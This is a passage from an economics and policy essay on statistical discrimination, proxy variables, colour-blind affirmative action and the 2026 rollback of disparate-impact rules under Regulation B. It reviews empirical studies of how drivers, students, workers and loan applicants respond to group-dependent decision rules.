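Removing group membership from the formula doesn't stop a lender from inferring it. As an extreme case, Fryer and Loury describe a college that can work out an applicant's race perfectly from her name and date of birth. The college could in effect set a separate threshold for each race and still say truthfully that it held everyone to one non-racial standard. They add that at some point the search for perfect proxies stops being colour-blind in any meaningful sense.

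An imperfect proxy for group membership can bring back the lender's problem. Suppose the two groups are equally large and live in two districts, with nine tenths of group A in the first and nine tenths of group B in the second. The lender ignores group membership but includes the district in its formula. If it promises a threshold of 0.5, 61% of people in the first district and 41% in the second prepare. Once they have prepared, the most profitable thresholds are 0.04 in the first district and 0.87 in the second. Using the district therefore moves the second district's threshold most of the way from the promised 0.5 to 0.98, the threshold the lender would set for group B if it could see group membership directly.

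The slide then follows as before, and eventually nobody in the second district gets a loan, including the tenth of group A who live there, even though they have group A's lower costs.

An applicant can change her address but not her race or sex. But moving would not make her more likely to repay, so a rule that rewards moving gives her the wrong incentive. Taken literally, Jung and colleagues' advice to use only information that people's own choices affect is therefore too permissive. The lender should ask whether it wants to encourage the choices that improve a feature.

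A ban on named variables catches little of this, because a model with hundreds of inputs can combine several harmless-looking ones into a good guess about group membership. A regulator could instead compare the finished rule's error rates across groups, but that requires data on group membership. In 2003 California voters rejected Proposition 54, which would have stopped state and local government from collecting information that classified people by race. The measure would have made it hard to check whether any public body was ignoring race.

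### Helping a group without naming it

A college can also favour a group on purpose by giving other traits that are relatively common among the applicants it wants to help more weight than their value as evidence would justify. Fryer and Loury call this colour-blind affirmative action and credit Chan and Eyster with first describing it. When Fryer and Loury wrote, California guaranteed places at public universities to pupils in the top 4% of their high school classes, Florida to the top 20% and Texas to the top 10%. Because high schools differ in their racial make-up, these guarantees made the intake more diverse without any mention of race.

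They argue that changing the weights is inefficient. A college that wants more students from one group does best to rank the applicants within each group by how well it expects them to perform and then set a lower cut-off for the group it wants to help. Changing the weights also misranks applicants within each group.

An invented example illustrates the size of the loss. A college judges applicants on a test and on their activities outside class, which matter equally for how well they will do. Within each group, the two scores are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 10. One group averages 10 points less on the test, and the groups do equally well on activities. The college could halve the weight on the test for everyone. It could instead keep the equal weights and add about 3.7 points to the total of each applicant from the lower-scoring group, which would admit the same number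 of students from each group as halving the weight. Students admitted by reweighting would beat their own group's average by 5% less than students admitted with the bonus.

That loss is modest, but applicants also respond. Halving the weight on the test halves the credit every applicant in both groups gets for an extra point, so they all have less reason to study for it. The bonus leaves that credit unchanged. Schemes based on class rank encourage pupils to enrol in schools or courses where they expect to be near the top. Fryer and Loury therefore expect colour-blind affirmative action to be inefficient in the long run too, and think it could lower the academic quality of the whole applicant pool.

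The comparison favours the open policy only if the college is allowed to use it. A college that can't use it has to choose between reweighting and doing nothing. Reweighting also helps some people a racial bonus would miss. Fryer and Loury note that moving weight from academic to social characteristics helps low-income white applicants as well as black and Hispanic ones.

### The law as a promise

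Unlike a single lender, a law can bind every lender at once, before applicants decide whether to prepare. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination in lending by sex or marital status, and Congress extended it in 1976 to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and some other grounds. Under Regulation B, which sets out how lenders must comply, a statistical credit score may include age if it doesn't count against elderly applicants, but no other protected trait. If groups A and B were races, a lender could not openly use thresholds of −0.07 and 0.98.

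Proxies are harder for the law to deal with. From 1977 Regulation B also referred to an "effects test", better known as disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking policy can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group much more than others and has no legitimate justification. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, published a final rule that removes the test. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Act prohibits neutral criteria only when they work as proxies that someone designed or applied intending to help or harm people because of a protected trait.

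The lender that uses districts probably complies with the new rule, because it chose the variable to predict repayment, not to hurt group B. The old test might not have stopped it either, since the lender could have justified the variable by its predictive value. Neither version addresses how a variable affects people's reasons to prepare, which is the main concern in Jung and colleagues' argument. Oddly, under the new wording, a lender that reweighted its criteria to approve more of group B would seem to be at greater risk than one whose criteria shut group B out by accident, because it would be using proxies to help people because of a protected trait.

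The CFPB relied mainly on the text of the Act, which lacks the wording about effects that the Supreme Court has found in employment and housing laws. The Court has never decided whether the Act covers effects. The Bureau also argued that fear of liability may lead lenders to consider protected traits when designing their policies, which is close to Fryer and Loury's point about implicit quotas. Opponents wrote most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received. Many argued that Congress had meant to include the test and that it matters more as lenders adopt complex automated systems. An effects test can push lenders towards quotas, but without one, regulators lose their main tool against unintended proxies.

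The rule also limits programs meant to help particular groups. Regulation B used to let a for-profit lender set up a "special purpose credit program" for people who share a protected trait, if a written plan showed that they would probably be refused credit or get it on worse terms. Lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. To use other protected traits, they need evidence that each participant would otherwise be refused the loan because of the trait. In the lender example, giving group B a cheaper loan was the least expensive way to get as many of its members to prepare as in group A. A for-profit lender can't do that now if the groups are races or sexes, though it could offer the same terms to anyone with a low income, for example.

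Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction. An April 2025 executive order made it government policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Seven agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that encouraged special purpose credit programs (Volkova 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

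Two non-profit groups and two consultancies sued over the rule in Washington, DC, in May, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They argue that the rule is arbitrary and that the Bureau exceeded its powers and skipped required procedures. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that they did not ask for a preliminary injunction to stop the rule taking effect on 21 July. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts in October. Their lawyers' announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), cites 2023 figures showing that lenders refused mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and loan sizes. These figures alone can't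 show whether lenders applied different standards or saw other evidence, which is the difficulty Coate and Loury described.

The effects test was part of Regulation B for almost fifty years, but an agency removed it within six months of proposing to. Building a credit record takes many years, so someone deciding whether to start has to guess both what the rule is and whether it will last until she applies. She can rely more on a promise in a statute than on one in a regulation.

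Outside lending, the best-known limits are in statutes and court decisions. In 1991 Congress barred American employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This commits employers to a common signal threshold. If a test understates one group's ability, the employer cannot lower that group's cut-off and has to fix or replace the test. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions policies of Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

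The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer charge men and women different prices, even where sex predicts claims. A lower price for women gives no driver a reason to drive more carefully, so the ruling makes insurers' prices somewhat less accurate without weakening drivers' incentive to be careful. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Regulation B has a narrower exception for lenders that test themselves. Regulators need such rules to check whether a lender is keeping a group-blind promise, because the records that would reveal a broken promise could also help the lender break it.

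## How people actually respond

A law that commits lenders to a group-blind rule changes borrowers' behaviour only if they have some idea of the rule and think it worth responding to. The models assume both. The arguments about policing also depend on whether one group responds more strongly than another, which theory can't settle. Researchers have studied these questions on the road, in schools, in laboratories and on people's phones.

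### Drivers who expect scrutiny

Police can see a driver's race more easily by day than at night, so drivers who expect officers to single them out have more reason to slow down in daylight. *Endogenous Driving Behavior in Tests of Racial Profiling* (Kalinowski, Ross and Ross, 2021) used this to test whether people know about a group-dependent rule and respond to it. Among motorists stopped by police in Massachusetts and Tennessee, only Black drivers drove more slowly by day, and most of the difference came from the fastest drivers. Minority motorists were also the only group less likely to have a fatal accident in daylight.

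Most of the reasons traffic changes between day and night would affect every group. The result also fits the model of crime, in which extra scrutiny gives people more reason to obey a rule if the scrutiny falls mainly on those who break it. An officer with a radar gun can tell who is speeding. Slowing down would not have helped Black drivers if officers had stopped careful ones as readily as fast ones.

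This response can hide discrimination from researchers. A common test checks whether Black motorists make up a larger share of the people police stop by day than at night. Suppose a third of Black speeders slow down in daylight, and officers are one and a half times as likely to stop each of the others as they would be at night. Police then stop as many Black motorists by day as at night, and the test detects no discrimination. Kalinowski and colleagues calibrated a model of the response and concluded that the response biases such tests substantially.

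Fear of a fine may not be the main reason for the caution. *Black and Blue* (2023) reports an experiment in which people chose how fast to drive. After accounting for how much risk each person would tolerate and how likely each thought a ticket was, the researchers found that differences in expected fines could not explain the gap between Black and white subjects' speeds. Black subjects may have expected an encounter with an officer to be worse for them in ways unrelated to money. If so, the stakes differ by group even though the speed limit and the fine are the same, and a low offending rate in the group with higher stakes would be poor evidence that police treat it well.

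### When police stop singling people out

Paul Heaton's *Understanding the Effects of Anti-Profiling Policies* (2010) studies what happened after a racial profiling scandal pushed New Jersey police towards race-neutral policing. Annual arrests of minorities for vehicle theft fell by an estimated 16–33%. Vehicle thefts rose in areas where minorities lived, so the fall in arrests did not come from a fall in crime. The pattern was similar in Maryland, which had a comparable scandal several years earlier.

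Heaton's estimates do not suggest that minorities respond to policing more or less strongly than everyone else, which is the comparison Harcourt and Persico needed. But the study covers car theft, and drug couriers may respond differently. It also counts thefts by area, so the data don't identify who stole the cars.

Whom police search would still matter if both groups had the same elasticity. An elasticity compares percentage changes, whereas the effect on crime depends on how many people each extra search deters. In the earlier example, officers who search whoever is most likely to be carrying drugs search 40% of group X and 10% of group Y, and 30% of each group carry drugs. If the two elasticities were equal at that point, one more search of Y would deter four times as many people as one more search of X, so police could reduce crime by moving some searches to Y. Heaton's result would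 therefore support a step towards equal search rates, if it held for drug searches and police had equalised their success rates.

Profiling can also change the behaviour of people it doesn't target. Hackney and Glaser (2013), in *Reverse Deterrence in Racial Profiling*, gave participants extremely difficult anagrams and a chance to cheat. In one version, the administrator conspicuously singled out two Black confederates for scrutiny. White participants cheated more in this version than in the versions where the administrator singled out white people or no one. Black participants cheated at about the same rate in all three versions, so profiling Black people increased cheating overall.

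Harcourt warned about this effect, and here the profiled group did not offset it by becoming more careful. But participants could see whom the administrator was watching, so those who weren't being watched knew at once that they were unlikely to be caught. Motorists have to learn their chances of being caught from experience or from other people. The stakes were also small compared with those of a real crime.

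### Effort before college

Race-conscious admissions are a group-dependent rule that most applicants have heard of. Selective colleges set a strict standard for most pupils, so in the models an easier standard should usually encourage them by moving the cut-off closer to the crossing point.

The evidence from schools mostly agrees. Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté studied a 2003 Supreme Court ruling that let universities in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi consider race in admissions again. Using national SAT data and Texas school records, they found that racial gaps in SAT scores, grades, attendance and college applications narrowed. White pupils' average SAT scores also rose, so the narrowing was not caused by white pupils trying less. The gains were concentrated among pupils in the top half of test scores, who were more likely to be near a selective college's cut-off.

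In India, which reserves college places and government jobs for some disadvantaged groups, Khanna estimated that the policy kept the average minority pupil in school for about 0.8 more years. Cotton, Hickman and Price ran an experiment in which pupils competed for cash prizes in a mathematics exam, and tracked how much they practised on a website. Favouring the disadvantaged group when awarding prizes increased average practice and exam scores among most of the pupils it was meant to help. The researchers attribute this to the prize seeming attainable.

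Other studies found little or no response. Antonovics and Backes found little evidence that the end of race-based admissions at the University of California in 1998 affected SAT scores or school grades, either overall or in the gap between groups. Francis and Tannuri-Pianto found no sign that the racial quotas the University of Brasília introduced in 2004 led applicants to work less hard before university.

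None of these studies found the drop in effort that the patronizing equilibrium predicts. This is some evidence for deliberate correction, although it comes mostly from selective institutions. A quota that lowered an already lenient standard could still do harm. The studies also measure different outcomes. An extra year at school is probably an improvement, but a higher SAT score may partly reflect coaching.

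The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against Harvard and the University of North Carolina should eventually provide another test. So far, though, comparisons of applicants from before and after the ruling mostly cover people who did much of their schooling under the old rules. A pupil who was 13 when the Court ruled is now 16 and has yet to apply.

### Hiring games in the laboratory

In Coate and Loury's model, a quota can either eliminate a stereotype or entrench it. Kidd, Carlin and Pot tested the model in a laboratory (*Experimenting with Affirmative Action*, 2008). Participants easily reproduced most features of the benign equilibrium, in which the stereotype disappears, but diverged from the patronizing equilibrium, in which it persists.

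Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) point out in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* that computers played the firms in this experiment and that the human workers invested more than they should have. The extra investment may explain why the expected equilibrium did not appear, since it arises only if workers invest less when the standard is lowered. Because the firms were computerised, the experiment also can't show whether human employers would have lost faith in the group.

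Dianat and colleagues had people play both firms and workers. Each round paired a firm with a worker labelled green or purple. The worker decided whether to invest in a skill at a cost c, and the firm decided whether to hire without knowing the worker's choice. The table shows what each earned.

| | Firm hires | Firm does not hire |
|---|---|---|
| Worker invests | worker 1,800 − c, firm 1,600 | worker 1,000 − c, firm 1,200 |
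| Worker does not invest | worker 1,400, firm 400 | worker 1,200, firm 1,200 |

A firm does better by hiring if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the worker has invested. A worker does better by investing only if the cost is low enough and she is likely enough to be hired. The two can therefore settle on investing and hiring, or on neither, much as in Arrow's model.

The researchers first made investing more expensive for purple workers, then made the costs equal. Everyone could see a moving average of how often workers of each colour had invested and been hired. In almost all sessions, firms kept hiring purple workers less often, and purple workers kept investing less. The participants had no reason to dislike a colour, so the past disadvantage alone sustained the gap in hiring and investment.

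Next, firms received a subsidy for each purple worker they hired. The difference between the colours practically disappeared, but it returned to its original level when the subsidy ended. Even a subsidy large enough to make hiring a purple worker profitable whatever the firm believed had no lasting effect. Some improvement remained only when the subsidy lasted twice as long as the other stages.

Firms' stated beliefs about purple workers barely changed, even though these workers invested more while the subsidy lasted. Firms hired them for the subsidy and stopped when it ended.

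This weakens the case for temporary help. In the version of the lender example where a temporary quota works, the gains last only if the lender raises its estimate of how many people in group B have prepared. If, when the quota ended, the lender still believed that only 20% had prepared, it would set a threshold of 1.89. About 18% would then prepare, and the share preparing would gradually fall back to zero.

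The design can't test whether an easy standard reduces effort, because a worker who is certain to be hired has the strongest reason to invest. Dianat and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd that could answer this question because it kept Coate and Loury's noisy test. Workers invested significantly more after affirmative action ended than while it was in place. So a quota can reduce effort in the laboratory when it makes the test matter less, but in that experiment the reduction didn't outlast the quota.

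Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017) found that managers' bias affected how minority cashiers worked in a French grocery chain. The cashiers' schedules paired them with different managers on different days, more or less at random. On days with a manager whom a psychological test had identified as biased, minority cashiers were absent more often, left earlier and scanned items more slowly, while other cashiers' work did not change. As in Arrow's and Coate and Loury's models, bias produced the poor performance that a biased manager might expect, but the mechanism was different. The biased managers seem to have interacted less with minority cashiers, who then put in less effort, and changing the standard for promotion would not fix that.

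### Whether people can work out the rule

In studies of roads and schools, researchers can't tell exactly what people knew about the rule. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, controlled what people knew. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded their phone use, similar to the lending apps that turn such data into credit scores. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people instead.

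In some weeks the app paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. People did more of what the app paid for, especially if it was easy to do. Payment had 49 times as strong an effect on the number of texts they sent as on the number of people they called during working hours.

In other weeks, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they were, for instance, high earners. Some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator for trying it out. When people couldn't see the formula, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, less than the 50% expected by chance. When they could see it, 75.4% did, though most of the individual changes were not statistically significant.

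The income formula paid people for outgoing calls and deducted money for outgoing texts. People who could not see the formula made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what it rewarded, although neither change was statistically significant. They may have had some idea of how rich people use phones, but the formula reflected patterns that few people would guess.

The people who saw the formula also had a lot of help understanding it. People in focus groups struggled with decimals, so the app offered "3 Ksh per 10 text messages" instead of 0.3 shillings per message (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight 2026, online appendix). A lender that published its formula in a legal notice shouldn't expect the same response.

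People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to game the app as those at the 10th. Technical skill explained more of this variation than any other characteristic the researchers tried, but people with advanced skills had only a 9% advantage, so most of the variation remains unexplained. These results support the assumption that gaming is harder for some people than for others, but they don't show that the difficulty differs between demographic groups by anything like the factor of two in the college example.

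People also respond to rules outside experiments. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, cites a finding that after a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, to seem poorer. In Colombia, local officials learned how a social programme decided who was eligible, and the resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

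People can see a rule and still respond to it poorly. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked 100 Americans to advise a relative who was applying to college. An AI system would score the application, and a bar chart showed the exact weight the system gave each part. Participants had ten hours to divide between the parts. Each participant saw two or four parts, with either similar or unequal weights.

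| Parts of the application | Weights | Best answer | All ten hours on one part | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | similar | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | similar | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | unequal | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| 4 | unequal | 1 | 1 | 22 |

Only 6 of the 48 people who saw unequal weights found the best answer. The most common mistake was to spread the time too evenly. With four unequal parts, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the interview and none on the LinkedIn profile, but 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the profile. Participants were paid by the hour and were advising an imaginary relative, so people might do better when they have more at stake. But these participants had a complete and truthful explanation, which most loan applicants don't get.

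Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a firm can do worse when people misread its rule in these ways than when they game it perfectly, because qualified people may stop short of the cut-off.

People often learn about a rule from other people. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2026), in *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics*, simulate this with loan applicants who copy more successful ones, but their study has no human participants. In the simulation, applicants often do worse when there are fewer lenders. If people mostly learn from members of their own group, as Liu and colleagues assume, news of approvals will spread slowly in a group that lenders have rarely approved.

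In the lender example, suppose the lender commits to a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, but some members of group B haven't heard of the commitment or don't believe it, and so never prepare. The lender breaks even on the group only if about 31% of its members prepare, and 38% of those who know about the commitment and believe it do. The lender therefore loses money on group B unless about four fifths of the group know about the commitment and believe it, so it has to advertise the commitment.

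### Deciding whether to apply

People can also respond by not applying. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) models job candidates who must pass an automated screen and then a costly but accurate test, such as a trial period. Candidates don't know whether they will pass, but they see a published figure for what share of the people in their group who passed the screen turned out to be qualified. They apply if that share is at least as large as the cost of the test divided by the value of the job.

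This gives predictive parity an advantage that the incentive argument leaves out. Under the lender's common signal threshold, 80% of the people approved in group A have prepared, compared with 58% in group B. If an employer screened candidates with the same results, and the test cost candidates 60% of the value of the job, everyone in group A would apply and nobody in group B would. Under the predictive parity rule, 62% of the people approved in each group have prepared, so everyone would apply, although fewer of them would have prepared.

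Horowitz and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a firm can determine for each group whether its members apply. They used real data but simulated the candidates' decisions, so nobody has yet shown that job-seekers read approval statistics for their group or act on them. This would be worth testing if regulators make firms publish those statistics, as many fairness proposals would.

### Changing the group on record

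So far, we have assumed that group membership is fixed and visible. But people can often hide or change what a decision-maker sees, and they have good reason to if the rule depends on it.

In 2016 Sonia Kang and three colleagues published a study of "whitened" résumés, from which applicants have removed or disguised signs of their race, for example by changing a first name or leaving out an ethnic organisation. When the researchers sent fictional applications to real employers, 25% of whitened résumés from Black candidates led to a callback, compared with 10% of unaltered ones. For Asian candidates the figures were 21% and 11.5%.

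The study also tested whether people know the rule they face. In a laboratory experiment, minority students whitened their résumés less when a job advertisement said that the employer valued diversity. But real employers who made such statements discriminated against unaltered résumés as much as other employers did. The students responded sensibly to what they had been told, but their response would have led to fewer callbacks. A diversity statement can therefore leave applicants worse off than no statement if the employer doesn't act on it.

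People are also more likely to say they belong to a group when membership benefits them. Francis and Tannuri-Pianto found that the quotas in Brasília led some applicants to misrepresent their race and others, especially those with the darkest skin, to start considering themselves black. A university would have trouble telling these two responses apart from the forms alone, though only the first is cheating. Conversely, Harvard reported that 8% of the first class it admitted after the 2023 ruling did not state their race, up from 4% the year before. The figures don't show whether those students wanted to hide their race or just thought it no longer mattered.

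An organisation can also respond by choosing which groups it recruits from. *Profiling, Screening and Criminal Recruitment* (Cotton and Li, 2013) models a drug cartel or terrorist cell that picks recruits partly by their appearance, while an officer decides how often to screen each group. No individual changes group, but the groups' offending rates still depend on the screening. The paper is theoretical and fits border and airport checks better than ordinary crime.

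Decision-makers alter records too. Luh (2022), in *Not so black and white*, analysed every highway search in Texas from 2010 to 2015 and found that some troopers recorded minority drivers as white after a search found nothing. This makes searches of minorities look more successful than they were. If officers find drugs in 15 of 100 searches of Hispanic drivers and record 15 of the 85 failed searches as searches of white drivers, the apparent success rate rises from 15% to almost 18%. Luh estimates that misreporting raised the success rate for Hispanic drivers by 17%.

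Knowles and colleagues' test looks for lower success rates in one group, so a trooper who misreports in this way could pass it. Jung and colleagues' check for unequal error rates has the same weakness. A regulator who uses group data to audit a lender therefore needs either data the lender did not collect or a way to verify the lender's data. In Texas, public scrutiny made misreporting harder, and the troopers who had misreported then fared worse in their careers.

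### From roads and schools to automated rules

Drivers know about police profiling from experience, family and the news, and Americans have argued about race in college admissions for decades. But a loan applicant can't see whether a credit model sets a stricter threshold for her group, and the Kenyan results suggest that a hidden formula gives people almost no useful guidance. A lender's posterior threshold would therefore discourage group B only if people noticed its results, perhaps because their relatives kept getting refused. Noticing could take years. People could also be discouraged where no such threshold exists, if they mistake low approval rates for a stricter rule.

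How people respond also depends on the behaviour involved. A driver can slow down in seconds and see at once whether a police car follows, whereas preparing for a loan takes years, and a person who prepares may never learn whether it made the difference. A model like Penn and Patty's also suits ongoing choices such as speeding, but not the choice to get a degree, which people make once or twice. The Kenyan participants had a week, and sending extra texts for money is pure gaming. Their responses are good evidence of how people would manipulate a phone-based credit score, but provide very little evidence of whether it would make them better borrowers. The schooling studies are a better guide to that, though admissions officers read whole applications and do not apply a formula.

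Automated rules might adjust better than people do when a group's behavior changes. The laboratory firms held on to their low opinion of purple workers, but a lender that refits its model every month would change its estimate of a group as soon as repayments improved, provided it was lending to that group. The laboratory firms could see how often purple workers invested even when nobody hired them. A lender that refuses everyone in group B sees no repayments from them, so refitting its model teaches it nothing new about the group. A temporary quota would provide the missing data, so its effects might last longer with an automated lender than they did in the laboratory.

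None of the phone or college-advice experiments gave different groups different rules, and the hiring and cheating experiments did not use an algorithm. Regulation B would make it hard for an American lender to test different cut-offs by race or sex. Researchers could instead combine the existing designs. They could assign people to colours at random, as Dianat and colleagues did, pay them through an app for passing a test they can study for, and give one colour a stricter cut-off. If only half the participants saw the cut-offs, researchers could measure how much of the response to an unequal rule comes from the rule itself and how much from knowing about it.
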